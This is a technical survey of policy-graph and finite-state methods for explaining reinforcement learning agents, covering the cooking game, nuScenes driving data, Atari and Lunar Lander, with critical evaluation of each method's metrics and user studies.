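If the agent spends 10 percent of its time in A and 5 percent in B, a threshold of 0.5 gives an interpretability of 15 percent and a reliability of 91 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes A, so interpretability falls to 5 percent and reliability rises to 98 percent.

This reliability score is easy to overrate. It averages values that are all at least C, so a threshold of 0.5 guarantees a reliability of at least 50 percent. The intention values also come from the graph itself, so a reliability of 91 percent is a predicted rate of fulfilment, which can be wrong if the graph's edges are wrong. A tester could check the prediction by counting how often the agent fulfilled the attributed intentions in new runs.

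### What the intentions revealed

Intention also gives new answers to the three questions. When asked what the agent intends to do, the program lists the desires whose intention reaches the threshold. To answer "How do you plan to do it?", the program follows the successor states with the highest intention. For one state of an agent trained with the human imitator, the answer was to collect the soup in a dish, go right, go down and serve, with the intention rising from 0.82 to 1.

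"Why would you do a in s?" becomes a question about purpose. The program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

Σ P(s'|s, a) I_d(s') − I_d(s)

If the result is positive, the action furthers the desire. If not, the program can still report the chance that the intention rises, which would cover a gamble such as buying a lottery ticket. When no desire fits, the program labels the action unintentional, which means only that the tester's list of desires doesn't explain it.

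Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires in the cooking game: to serve soup, to start a new pot, and to add onions to a pot already in use. With a threshold of 0.5, they attributed an intention to one agent in the divided kitchen 77 percent of the time, with a reliability of 91 percent. In the single room, they attributed an intention to agents that specialised in serving only about 15 percent of the time, because those agents appeared idle for most of the game. The graphs also showed how each pair divided the cooking and serving.

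An agent that moved at random also scored high on reliability. It had an attributed intention less than 0.1 percent of the time, in states where random moves happened to complete the task. A tester who saw only the reliability score could mistake the random agent for a purposeful one.

The researchers then plotted the intentions over a single game and looked for stretches that the graph did not explain. They flag two kinds. In an unintentional region, no intention reaches the threshold. In an unfulfilled region, an intention appears but the agent doesn't carry it out. One game of the agent trained with the human imitator, in the divided kitchen, contained both:

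- Around steps 40 to 70 the agent seemed to intend to cook in either of two pots and then settled on one. The researchers found that it alternated between pots in no consistent order, which delayed the soup.
- From step 200 to 280 the graph attributed no intention. Both pots held finished soup and the agent needed a dish, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of passing one.
- From step 300 to the end the agent stood beside the service counter with soup in its hands and never served it. It alternated between trying to pick up an onion on the counter in front of it and turning to face another way.

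The last of these is a real failure of the policy that a tester could easily miss in an average score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear of onions and had never seen one there while it carried soup. They did not test this explanation, but they suggest further training on such cases. The situation was also absent from the graph, so a tester could use the graph to locate the failure but not to explain it.

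### Recorded driving

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving recorded by a sensor-equipped car. They used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, about 33,000 frames in all. Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering and lane position, nearby signs and crossings, and the people and objects in front of it. These predicates can combine in 122,880 ways, nearly four times the number of frames. The dataset doesn't label actions, so the researchers inferred them by applying fixed thresholds to speed, acceleration and steering.

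They treat the recorded car as an autonomous vehicle but do not say whether software or a person was driving. The graph therefore describes how the car moved in these scenes, and it may be of little use for understanding any particular neural network.

The researchers defined safe desires, such as keeping in lane and stopping for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. The results below use a threshold of 0.5.

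| Desire | Share of time attributed | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire at all | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The first three rows imply that the safe and unsafe intentions overlap. If they never occurred together, the total would be 81.6 percent, so about 5.9 of the 6.2 percentage points of unsafe intention fall in states that also have a safe intention. For example, a car can keep to its lane while it drives past a stop sign. The definitions also make the figures harder to interpret, because the desires to obey and to ignore a stop sign apply in essentially the same states. Braking or stopping fulfils the desire to obey, while any other action fulfils the desire to ignore. A car that holds its speed for half a second and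 then brakes would fulfil both, so the 3.2 percent figure does not measure how often cars break the law.

Montese and colleagues interpret the missing 16.4 percent for crosswalks as cases where the car did not slow down for a pedestrian. They suggest innocent explanations, such as pedestrians outside the car's lane or police officers directing traffic, which a more specific predicate might separate. The dataset also lacks the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed every light was red, and the graph cannot distinguish driving through a green light from running a red one.

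The graph was better at exposing problems in the data. When the researchers built separate graphs for day and night, the vehicle showed an intention to obey a stop sign 2.6 percent of the time by day and to ignore one 3.6 percent of the time, but it showed neither intention at night. The researchers name three possible causes, of which only the first would be a fault in the vehicle: poor detection in the dark, wrong labels, and night recordings made in areas without stop signs.

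When the researchers compared the graph with a single scene, they also found that the car had begun to change lanes well before the graph showed an intention to do so. They traced the delay to the dataset's map, which lacks part of a lane divider that exists on the real road.

Later in the same scene, another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. The program's explanation for braking was that it furthered a change to the left lane, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason is that the car was avoiding a collision, but the researchers had not listed that among the desires, a gap they acknowledge. The gap is serious for a tester because the program gave a purpose in the one dangerous moment of the scene, when "no explanation" would have been more accurate.

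### What the recordings leave out

All of these graphs depend on the situations that came up in the recorded runs. The cook holding soup and facing an onion was in a state that did not appear in 1,500 recorded games. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the same limitation affects answers to "Why did you not do b?", because a graph holds little or no evidence about an action that the agent rarely took. Small samples leave out many transitions, and more recordings help only if they include the missing situations.

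Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, propose querying the agent instead of learning from recorded traces. They object that what the traces do contain can also be misleading. If the light happened to be on whenever a robot picked up a box, a program that learns from traces may conclude that the robot needs the light. In their experiments, the accuracy of such programs rose and fell as more traces were added.

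The program connects the agent to a simulator and gives it a starting state and a plan. For example, a truck and a package are at one location, and the plan is to load the package, drive to a second location and unload it. The agent carries out as much of the plan as it can, and the program receives the number of steps completed and the final state. The program uses these responses to learn the preconditions and effects of each action, expressed in terms that the user supplied.

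Two actions and five simple facts allow about 280 million models by the paper's count, so asking about each one separately would take far too long. Instead, the program starts with a very incomplete model and adds one detail at a time. Each detail has three versions: a given fact must be true before a given action, must be false, or doesn't matter (and likewise for the action's effects). The program chooses a query for which two versions predict different responses, and the agent's response eliminates at least one of them. This also eliminates every fuller model that contains the rejected version, including three models with one more detail and nine with two more.

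Verma and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct model if the user's terms can express that model and each action has fixed preconditions and effects. The robot in the slippery corridor does not meet the second condition, because the same step sometimes takes it to the goal and sometimes to the edge of the pit. When both conditions hold, a tester can repeat the queries after a software update instead of waiting for new recordings.

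But the queries answer only half of the objection. They establish what would happen if the agent carried out a given plan, which corresponds to the environment's part of an edge, P(s'|s, a), but not which action the agent would choose, P(a|s). In the cooking game, they could show that an agent holding soup can serve it while an onion lies on the counter. To learn whether the agent would serve it, the tester has to put the agent in that situation and let its own policy act. That is possible in a simulator that can start from any state, but not with a fixed set of driving recordings.

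## Graphs whose states are chosen by an algorithm

An algorithm that groups states by what the agent does in them might find distinctions that people overlook, such as whether the pole in CartPole is steadily tilted. The tester then has to work out what each group means. People also still have to supply meaningful features for these methods to split on, or words to label the groups with.

Abstract Policy Graphs and CAPS need more than recorded runs. Both use the agent's value function, which is its learned estimate of the future reward from each state, and a tester needs some access to the agent's internals to get it.

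### Splitting groups by value

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced Abstract Policy Graphs for agents that always take the same action in a given state. The algorithm takes the policy, the value function and a set of recorded transitions as input. The transitions can date from training, because the algorithm first discards any whose action the finished policy would not take. Discarding them avoids the problem with Kolonin's evidence counts, which mix early play with current play.

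The algorithm begins with one group of states for each action and then splits the groups on yes-or-no features of the state. The importance of feature f in group c is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. The algorithm splits on the feature with the largest importance in any group, ignoring the sign, and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.

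Suppose the two average values differ by 3 and ε is 1. If half the states have the feature, its importance is 1.5 and the algorithm splits the group. If only 5 percent have it, the importance is 0.65 and the states stay together. The algorithm can therefore leave states that differ in a rare feature in the same group, even when that feature makes a large difference to the agent's expected value. Topin and Veloso treat ε as a limit on how much the expected value changes when one feature flips. But the square root in their formula is at most one half, so the change can be 2ε, or more if the feature is rare.

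Value was chosen as the basis for merging states because it is usually available and because states with similar values probably have similar futures. The second reason is only a rule of thumb, since two corridors of equal length can have the same value but lead to different rooms. Equal value is also a weaker condition than the one that makes merging mathematically safe.

### Filling in the edges

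A lookup table now gives the group of each recorded state. The algorithm starts with a matrix of zeros and goes through the transitions in each group. For each transition, it adds 1 divided by the group's size to the entry for the group that the agent reached. For example, if a group holds 40 transitions, of which 30 lead to group B, 6 lead to group C and 4 end the run, its row contains 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

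Every transition that ends a run leads to one extra node. That node has an edge to itself with probability 1, so its row also sums to 1 and the matrix is a valid Markov chain. A tester who wants the probability of failure needs to change this step and use a separate node for each kind of ending. Otherwise, in the graph of the robot beside the pit, the goal and the pit would become the same node, and the chance of reaching it would be 100 percent.

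The algorithm's worst-case running time is proportional to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features. Topin and Veloso tested it on an invented manufacturing task in which an agent makes items from other items. A state records which items the agent holds, so each extra item doubles the number of states. The tests ranged from 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. The number of nodes, which they published only as a chart, grew more slowly than the number of items. In one example, a node covered all states in which the agent held items 2 and 3 and was about to make item 1. The recipe for item 1 was exactly those two items, so a person could check the node against the task.

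Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm under favourable conditions. The recordings for the size test covered half of the states in which a run could continue, or about 268 million states in the largest task. In a task with 32,768 states, though, the graph still identified which features mattered to the agent more than 93 percent of the time when the recordings covered only a tenth of the states. Topin and Veloso also computed the policies and values exactly, without a neural network. A deep agent's value estimates can be wrong, and the algorithm would then split the states in the wrong places.

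### Clusters first, words afterwards

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) designed *CAPS* to produce graphs that people without technical training could read, for both deterministic and stochastic policies. It uses at most 500 recorded steps, each with the agent's value estimate and the entropy of its choice of action. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) extended the method in a journal version, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*.

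The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly among the real records and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. A decision tree sorts points by a series of threshold questions, so some of its branches end in regions where real records are dense. Cutting the tree near the root gives a few broad clusters, and cutting it further down gives many narrow ones. CAPS chooses the height with the lowest score:

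score = ζ + H + α × (number of clusters)

Here ζ is the transition error, the average squared difference between a cluster's value and the value implied by the clusters that follow it. H is the average entropy of the agent's actions within a cluster, and α is a penalty for size. The invented figures below show how much the penalty matters.

| Clusters | ζ | H | Score with α = 0.05 | Score with α = 0.01 |
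| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

The higher penalty gives nine clusters and the lower one gives twenty. The score accounts for readability only through α, which someone has to choose. The published formula for ζ also leaves out the reward earned on the current step, so even a perfect graph would have an error in a task that gives a reward at every step.

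CAPS fills in the edges much as Topin and Veloso do, but it attaches the actions and their probabilities to them. It then labels the clusters with user-written predicates. Because the labels come last, a poor set of predicates produces poor labels but does not change the graph's predictions. A label includes every predicate that is true in more than a preset share of the cluster's states. CAPS joins mutually exclusive predicates with "or" and strongly correlated ones with "and".

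McCalmon and colleagues compare these labels with the ones from Hayes and Shah's method, in which a single exception can rule out a predicate. For one CartPole cluster, that method produced no label. The CAPS label described an upright pole and a cart that was on the left or in the middle and moving left or right, which excludes very little. A cluster may not match any concept a tester has, and a fluent label can make this hard to notice.

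CAPS also marks as critical the tenth of clusters where the agent's choice of action has the lowest entropy. Low entropy shows that the agent acts consistently, but the action may not matter. An agent that moved at random at the edge of a pit would have high entropy there, so CAPS would not mark that state as critical, even if it were the most dangerous in the graph. For agents without action probabilities, CAPS uses the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values. This is closer to what a tester wants, though it relies on the agent's own estimates of how much the action matters.

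The 2023 version can force the agent to take a different action in a critical state and then let its policy continue, which produces evidence about actions the agent rarely takes. The graph also shows each cluster's probability of failure, but this comes from a separate neural network trained on about 100,000 samples, so a reader can't derive it from the edges. In Blackjack, the edges wouldn't be enough to derive it anyway, because wins and losses both lead to a node called "End of Game".

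### What readers got from the graphs

McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on Blackjack, Cliffworld, CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. Liu and colleagues replaced CartPole and Lunar Lander with two grid tasks, Gridworld and Taxi. Both teams compared CAPS with Abstract Policy Graphs and with Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor's 2016 method, which clusters states by hand-made features. They measured fidelity as the share of about 2,000 steps on which the agent took the action the graph predicted.

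The fidelity results appear only as bar charts. According to Liu and colleagues, CAPS did as well as the other methods or better, except in Cliffworld, where Abstract Policy Graphs came close to memorising the action for each state. Fidelity does not measure whether the edges lead to the right next states.

The user study used Mountain Car, in which a car too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right of a valley must first back up the left slope to gain momentum. Each of 163 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one frame from a run. Those with a graph chose the node that matched the frame, learned which node was correct, and then predicted the agent's next action. Those without a graph only predicted the action.

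| Graph shown | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | n/a | 3% | n/a |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Both papers highlight a larger gap, 80 percent against 10 percent, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses to each graph, as the table in the 2022 paper shows. The gap of 70 percent against 16 percent is still large, but it doesn't show that CLTree finds better groups, because CAPS was the only graph with labels in words. The nodes in the Abstract Policy Graph were unlabelled, and workers using it did no better than guessing among three actions even after learning the right node. A fairer test of the clustering would have put the same kind of labels on all the graphs.

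Liu and colleagues also let students ask "what if" questions about two agents. In Gridworld, confidence in understanding the agent rose for 29.4 percent of students and fell for 19.6 percent. In Mountain Car, it rose for 47.7 percent and fell for 18.2 percent. The abstract says it rose for 68.2 percent, which matches neither table. Confidence is a poor substitute for finding faults, since a persuasive but wrong graph could also raise it.

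### One tree for action, value and movement

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) comes close to the "scientific instrument" that Bewley had described. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards. It estimates each state's value as the sum of the rewards that followed, with later rewards counting for less. It then grows one decision tree whose splits are thresholds on named features, such as a speed of at least 0.045. Each leaf is a box in the state space that a tester can read as a rule.

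Each split should make the states on either side more alike in three respects, and the tester sets the weight of each.

- Action: splitting by action alone gives an ordinary surrogate of the policy. It could put two braking cars in one leaf even if one is about to crash and the other has plenty of room.
- Value: this criterion separates the two cars, because one has much worse prospects.
- Dynamics: the algorithm compares how the state changes from one step to the next, so a leaf gathers states that move in a similar direction. This helps the tester to predict where the agent goes after it leaves.

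Bewley and Lawry tried different weights for action, value and dynamics on a simulated car that drives along a road with a wall at each end. With up to 200 leaves, a tree with equal weights predicted action and dynamics almost as well as trees devoted to one or the other. The gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves, when a tree is still small enough that someone might try to read it. Equal weights made value prediction worse by a larger margin, and Bewley and Lawry eventually gave value three times the weight of action or dynamics.

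TripleTree also counts transitions differently. Suppose an agent always spends nine steps in a leaf and then moves to the next one. An Abstract Policy Graph would count eight transitions back to the same node and one to the next, which implies an 11 percent chance of leaving at every step, including the first. TripleTree counts the whole visit once, so it records a 100 percent chance of moving to the next leaf and an average stay of nine steps, which describes this agent much better.

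The researchers then recorded 100,000 steps of a deep reinforcement learning agent that lands a spacecraft, the best-scoring policy for this task in a public collection. They chose a tree with 450 leaves, far too many to take in as a graph, so they plotted a few features at a time and used the tree to simulate typical paths.

Although the task is symmetric, the agent earned more when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider curve and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground. It also overshot when correcting a tilt to one side but not the other. The policy had these weaknesses despite its excellent score, and nobody had to write a predicate for asymmetry to find them. Some of the simulated paths may never have occurred, though, so a tester should confirm the overshoot by starting the lander from mirrored positions.

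### How many nodes

More nodes usually give better predictions. In CAPS, both the transition error and the entropy of actions fell as the graphs grew. Workers best understood the graph whose size the score selected, so for human readers the extra accuracy was not worth the extra nodes.

Larger graphs also have fewer recorded steps per node. If CAPS divides 500 steps among nine clusters, each has about 56 on average, compared with ten if there are 50 clusters. The lunar lander tree had about 220 recorded steps per leaf. Bewley and Lawry decided when to stop growing it by checking its predictions on separate data, which guards against splits that only fit chance patterns in the recordings. A tree whose size is chosen this way can still be far too large for a person to read.

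In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) adapted CAPS to teams of robots that each act on what they can see nearby. Their user study compared a set of policy graphs, one per robot, with a compact diagram of which tasks the team completed, in what order, and which robots did them. Twenty participants answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they answered 3.1 of 6 questions correctly with the graphs and 4.25 with the diagrams.

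In the largest settings, the graphs had between 265 and 1,274 nodes in total, while the diagrams averaged between 7 and 20. These sizes are not directly comparable, because the graphs combined 100 runs and each diagram covered only one. Boggess and colleagues also used their own task features for the nodes instead of CLTree. In all four settings, the number of nodes exceeds the number of edges by exactly the number of robots. This happens when each robot's graph is a tree whose branches never rejoin, so the graphs apparently listed the different sequences of tasks without merging situations reached in different ways.

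The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result for CAPS on a single agent. It does show a limit of drawing a separate graph for each agent. Participants had to compare several graphs to work out how the agents cooperated, and the most likely path in each graph may not be part of the team's most likely behaviour.

Two other projects gave participants tasks closer to a tester's work. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had people debug a highway-driving agent by querying its behaviour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gave people summaries written by a language model and asked them to tell a goal-directed agent from a short-sighted one and a random one. A similar study of CAPS could show people the graphs of a sound agent and a faulty one and ask them which is which.

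## Graphs taken from inside the network

The algorithms in the last section split states on features that a person chose, such as a car's speed. A tester who can record a network's activations can instead group states that produce similar activations. The agent is then gray-box because the tester has access to its internals, as well as because a graph models its behavior. Activations have no names, so these groups are harder to interpret than splits on named features.

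### Clustering a game player's activations

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks that had learned to play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each agent they recorded 120,000 game states, along with the network's value estimates and the 512 activations of its last hidden layer.

Zahavy and colleagues use a simple maze to show why the choice of representation matters. An agent walks to a ball and then returns by an overlapping route. If states are grouped by position, the outward and return journeys share nodes, and the agent seems to change direction at random. They separated the journeys by hand, mirroring the coordinates of every state that came after the agent reached the ball. They argue that a deep Q-network learns to make such separations by itself.

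Their graph is called a semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP). "Aggregated" means that each node stands for many states, and "semi" means that one edge can cover many steps of play. They build it as follows:

1. Standard methods compress the 512 activations to 50 numbers and then to two, which give each state a position on a flat map. The second method, t-SNE, tries to keep close neighbours close but can distort longer distances. The value estimate is a third coordinate.
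2. K-means, a clustering algorithm, assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre. Zahavy and colleagues also take into account the states just before and after it, so a single odd frame is less likely to land in a different cluster from its neighbours.
3. Each stretch of play that starts in cluster i and ends when the agent enters cluster j counts as one use of the skill "i to j".
4. Counting these stretches gives each edge a probability, an average length and an average reward.
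5. The researchers repeat the process with different settings, from 15 to 25 clusters, and choose a graph that ranks well on four criteria. The clusters should be compact, the agent should rarely cross between them, its next cluster should be easy to predict, and the values computed from the graph should match the network's estimates.

The value of cluster i depends on where its edges lead:

v_i = Σ P_ij (r_ij + γ^k_ij v_j), summed over clusters j

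Here P_ij is the edge's probability, r_ij is the reward earned between the two clusters, k_ij is the number of steps, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. (The published matrix version has a plus sign where this equation requires a minus.) Suppose an agent always leaves a cluster after ten steps, earns 2 points on the way and enters a cluster worth 5. With γ at 0.99, the first cluster is worth 2 + 0.99^10 × 5, or about 6.5. The graph is consistent with the network if the network's average estimate for the states in that cluster is also about 6.5.

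Each skill has only one possible destination, so all randomness appears in the graph as the agent's choice of skill. The robot in the slippery corridor always takes the same action in C, but an SAMDP would show it choosing the skill "C to E" a fifth of the time. This matters little in Atari games that are almost deterministic, but in a noisier environment a tester couldn't distinguish the agent's decisions from chance. Zahavy and colleagues also drop edges with a probability below 0.1, which makes the graph easier to read but can remove a rare failure.

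They judged the graphs mainly by value and reward. The values computed from the graphs were close to the network's estimates. In most clusters, runs that more often took the edge with the highest computed value also earned more reward. Among runs left out of the model, high-scoring runs had transitions that resembled these edges more than those of low-scoring runs did. None of 10,000 graphs with random clusters did better than the chosen graph.

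The clusters therefore capture something relevant to reward, but none of these checks measures how closely the graph matches the agent's choices. The comparison of values is also partly circular, because the network's value estimates helped define the clusters. A companion paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), described the work as in progress and lacking quantitative results for its likelihood criteria.

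### Flaws in three agents

The Breakout agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the left side of the wall and keep the ball above the bricks. The SAMDP recovered most of this strategy automatically. The researchers found most of the agents' flaws through slower manual work. They coloured the map by hand-made features, such as the oxygen level in Seaquest, and looked through the frames in each region. They also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate.

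- In Breakout, the agent repeatedly returned to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them.
- In Seaquest, a submarine earns points at once for shooting enemies, but earns a reward for rescuing divers only after it has collected six and surfaced. The agent never collected more than two. It sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies, and its value estimates did not rise when it had one on board.
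- In Pacman, the network gave low values to states with a visible bonus box, although the box is worth 100 points. Training had capped every reward at 1, so the box earned the agent no more than an ordinary brick.
- The first states of a game, which the software pads with blank frames, formed isolated groups with wrong value estimates.

One Breakout cluster exposed a bug in the emulator, which sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. Saliency maps suggested that the networks relied on the score display. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that this reliance is why Breakout agents do badly on the second wall of bricks, which differs from the first only in the score on the screen. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but did not try it.

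They also tested whether the graph could warn an operator that a run was going badly. They built an SAMDP from 100 runs, then estimated one set of edge probabilities from the highest-scoring runs and another from the lowest-scoring. During each of 60 new runs, the program compared how likely the run's transitions so far were under each set. For example, if good runs go from cluster A to cluster C 20 percent of the time and bad runs do so 50 percent of the time, two such moves are 6.25 times as likely in a bad run. The program "ejected" a run, meaning it would hand control to a person, once the transitions were more likely under the set from the lowest-scoring runs.

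The runs that the program did not eject scored higher than the full set of 60, by 36 percent in Breakout, 20 percent in Seaquest and 4.7 percent in Pacman, so the graph did contain information about failure. But the gains come from leaving out runs, not from better play. Zahavy and colleagues don't report how many runs the program ejected or how early. The timing matters because a warning just before the last life is lost would improve these figures without helping an operator. Zahavy and colleagues also don't compare the graph with a simpler alarm, such as a fall in the network's value estimate.

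Later work has tried to produce clusters that are easier to name. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) describes one cluster from the platform game Ninja as the agent walking along a ledge and preparing to jump to a higher one.

### ARLIN and the lunar lander

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built the SAMDP into ARLIN, a software toolkit for finding an agent's likely points of failure before deployment. Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues introduced ARLIN in *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (2023). They took the SAMDP from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), another companion to the Atari work.

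ARLIN runs a trained model in its environment and records each observation, action and reward, along with internal data that the user selects. It then draws a map with t-SNE, clusters the records and calculates three averages for each cluster: the reward, the predicted return, and the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its most probable action). Finally, it draws an SAMDP with actions on the edges. A user can ask for the paths into any cluster, including clusters where runs end.

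Tapley and colleagues tried ARLIN on a publicly available agent for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing task that Bewley and Lawry also used. They first interpreted the averages, then looked at example frames from three of the clusters.

| Cluster | Averages | Interpretation | Example frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21, at the start | low confidence, low expected return | poor starting position | none shown |
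| 9, during flight | low reward, high confidence | late corrective move | lander moving left to get between the flags |
| 23, at the end | low expected return, low reward | expected failure | hard landing and crash |
| 24, at the end | high expected return, low reward | unexpected failure | lander flying off the screen |

Cluster 24 is the most useful result for a tester. An operator relying on the network's own estimate would have had no warning of the failure. The averages also distinguished this failure from an ordinary crash.

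The frames confirm that Tapley and colleagues labelled these clusters sensibly, but they don't show how often the agent flies off the screen, which starting positions lead there, or whether a different action would have prevented it. ARLIN can list the clusters and actions that lead into cluster 24, and a tester could start new runs from those states to find out. Tapley and colleagues did not report such a test.

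The confidence score is as ambiguous as the entropy score in CAPS. Tapley and colleagues note that low confidence can mean the agent has had too little training, the situation is difficult, or the choice of action makes no difference, and that high confidence can mean the situation is easy or very important.

### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

A deep Q-network chooses its action from the last few frames. A recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so it can respond to the same screen in different ways. A tester who clusters only the screens would not see why the responses differ.

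In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted recurrent policy networks into Moore machines. Like a finite-state controller, a Moore machine has an action on each node and an observation on each edge, and a table lists the next state for each combination of state and observation. Its states represent the agent's memory rather than situations in the environment, so the machine describes only the agent's part of a transition graph. To calculate the probability of a crash, a tester would also need a model of how the environment responds.

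The conversion relies on a quantised bottleneck, a small network that squeezes its input through a few units and then tries to reconstruct it. Each of these units can output only −1, 0 or 1. The function that feeds the rounding step is

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

Its slope at x = 0 is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a range of small inputs gives outputs close to 0. With an ordinary tanh function, training would rarely produce the middle value.

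Koul and colleagues first run the trained agent, with some random actions for variety, and record its memory and the features it extracts from each screen. They train one bottleneck on the memory records and another on the features, then insert both into the original network. They train this combined network further to match the original's action probabilities, because small reconstruction errors can hurt the agent's play. They then run the combined network and list every memory code, observation code and transition that occurs. A memory bottleneck with 64 units allows about 3.4 × 10³⁰ codes, but the Atari agents used fewer than 3,000.

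A standard algorithm then minimises the machine by merging states that never lead to different actions. Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have the same effect in every state. The table gives the ranges over four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | With bottlenecks | After further training | Memory states | After minimising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
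| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The bottlenecks are part of the network that plays the game, unlike a policy graph. In the first four games, the network with bottlenecks matched the original or came close. In Breakout and Space Invaders it performed worse, so the machine represents a weaker agent than the original. Koul and colleagues traced the loss in Breakout to a moment after the agent clears the first wall, when it has to press a button to continue. The original agent pressed the button, but the version with bottlenecks waited until the game timed out. This situation was so rare in the recordings that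 the bottlenecks had not learned to reconstruct it.

Koul and colleagues also tested the procedure on problems with known answers. It recovered the correct minimal machine in 11 of 12 tests on artificial tasks that required different kinds of memory. It also recovered the known machines for most of seven simple grammars. They name only the sixth grammar as an exception, but their results for the fifth include a machine with 115 states instead of the correct four.

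Some of the Atari machines described simple policies. In Freeway, the agent always moved up. In Bowling, the agent ignored the screen (open-loop control), performing a fixed sequence of actions and then repeating a loop. In Pong, each observation led to the same action whatever the memory state, so the agent appeared to need no memory. The other three games seemed to require both memory and the screen.

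### What minimising had hidden

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the small machines were hard to interpret. The algorithm merges states by their effect on actions, regardless of what they mean in the game. One state of the small MsPacman machine covered frames with a ghost close by and frames with no threat, as well as the start and end of the game. Merging also made routine steps look like decisions. In one Pong machine, only two of the 384 original states had more than one possible successor, but all four states of the minimised version did.

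Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the large machines and replaced each long unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. They also unrolled loops that the agent always repeated the same number of times, and merged parallel edges. These changes simplify the drawing without altering the agent's behaviour. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

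In Pong, one decision point remained. The agent passed through it once per round and entered one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops looked almost identical. They differed in the ball's starting position, which varied very slightly between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues could see no strategic reason to treat those rounds differently.

To check this, they used a method they call functional pruning, which removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. A branch stays out if the agent scores about as well without it. The table compares the results with those of ordinary minimisation, for the larger of two bottleneck sizes.

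| Task | Original states | Decision points: original | Pruned | Minimised | Score: original | Pruned | Minimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 404 | 404 | 404 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 | 197.3 | 147 |

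All seven Atari agents kept their scores with no decision points left, so a fixed sequence of actions was enough. Agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm, gave the same result. A saliency map would probably have misled a tester here, because it could correctly show that the network's choice depended on the ball but not that the choice did not affect the score.

The two accounts of Pong, one in which the agent needs no memory and one in which it ignores the screen, can both be right because the game was deterministic. Every run follows the same path, so the screen and the elapsed time each determine the other. A tester therefore cannot tell from recordings of that path whether an agent watches the ball or has memorised a sequence. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the ball's starting position, which would make the two agents behave differently.

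Pruning also changes the agent, so it shows that observations were unnecessary for the score but not that the original agent ignored them. In Pong, the original agent did use the ball's position to choose its loop. Bewley's distinction between task performance and fidelity applies here too.

CartPole and Lunar Lander start from random positions, so a fixed sequence of actions would not work. The pruned CartPole machine has four states and follows a readable rule. It keeps pushing left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until a similar rule switches it back. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed few decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not summarise the machine concisely.

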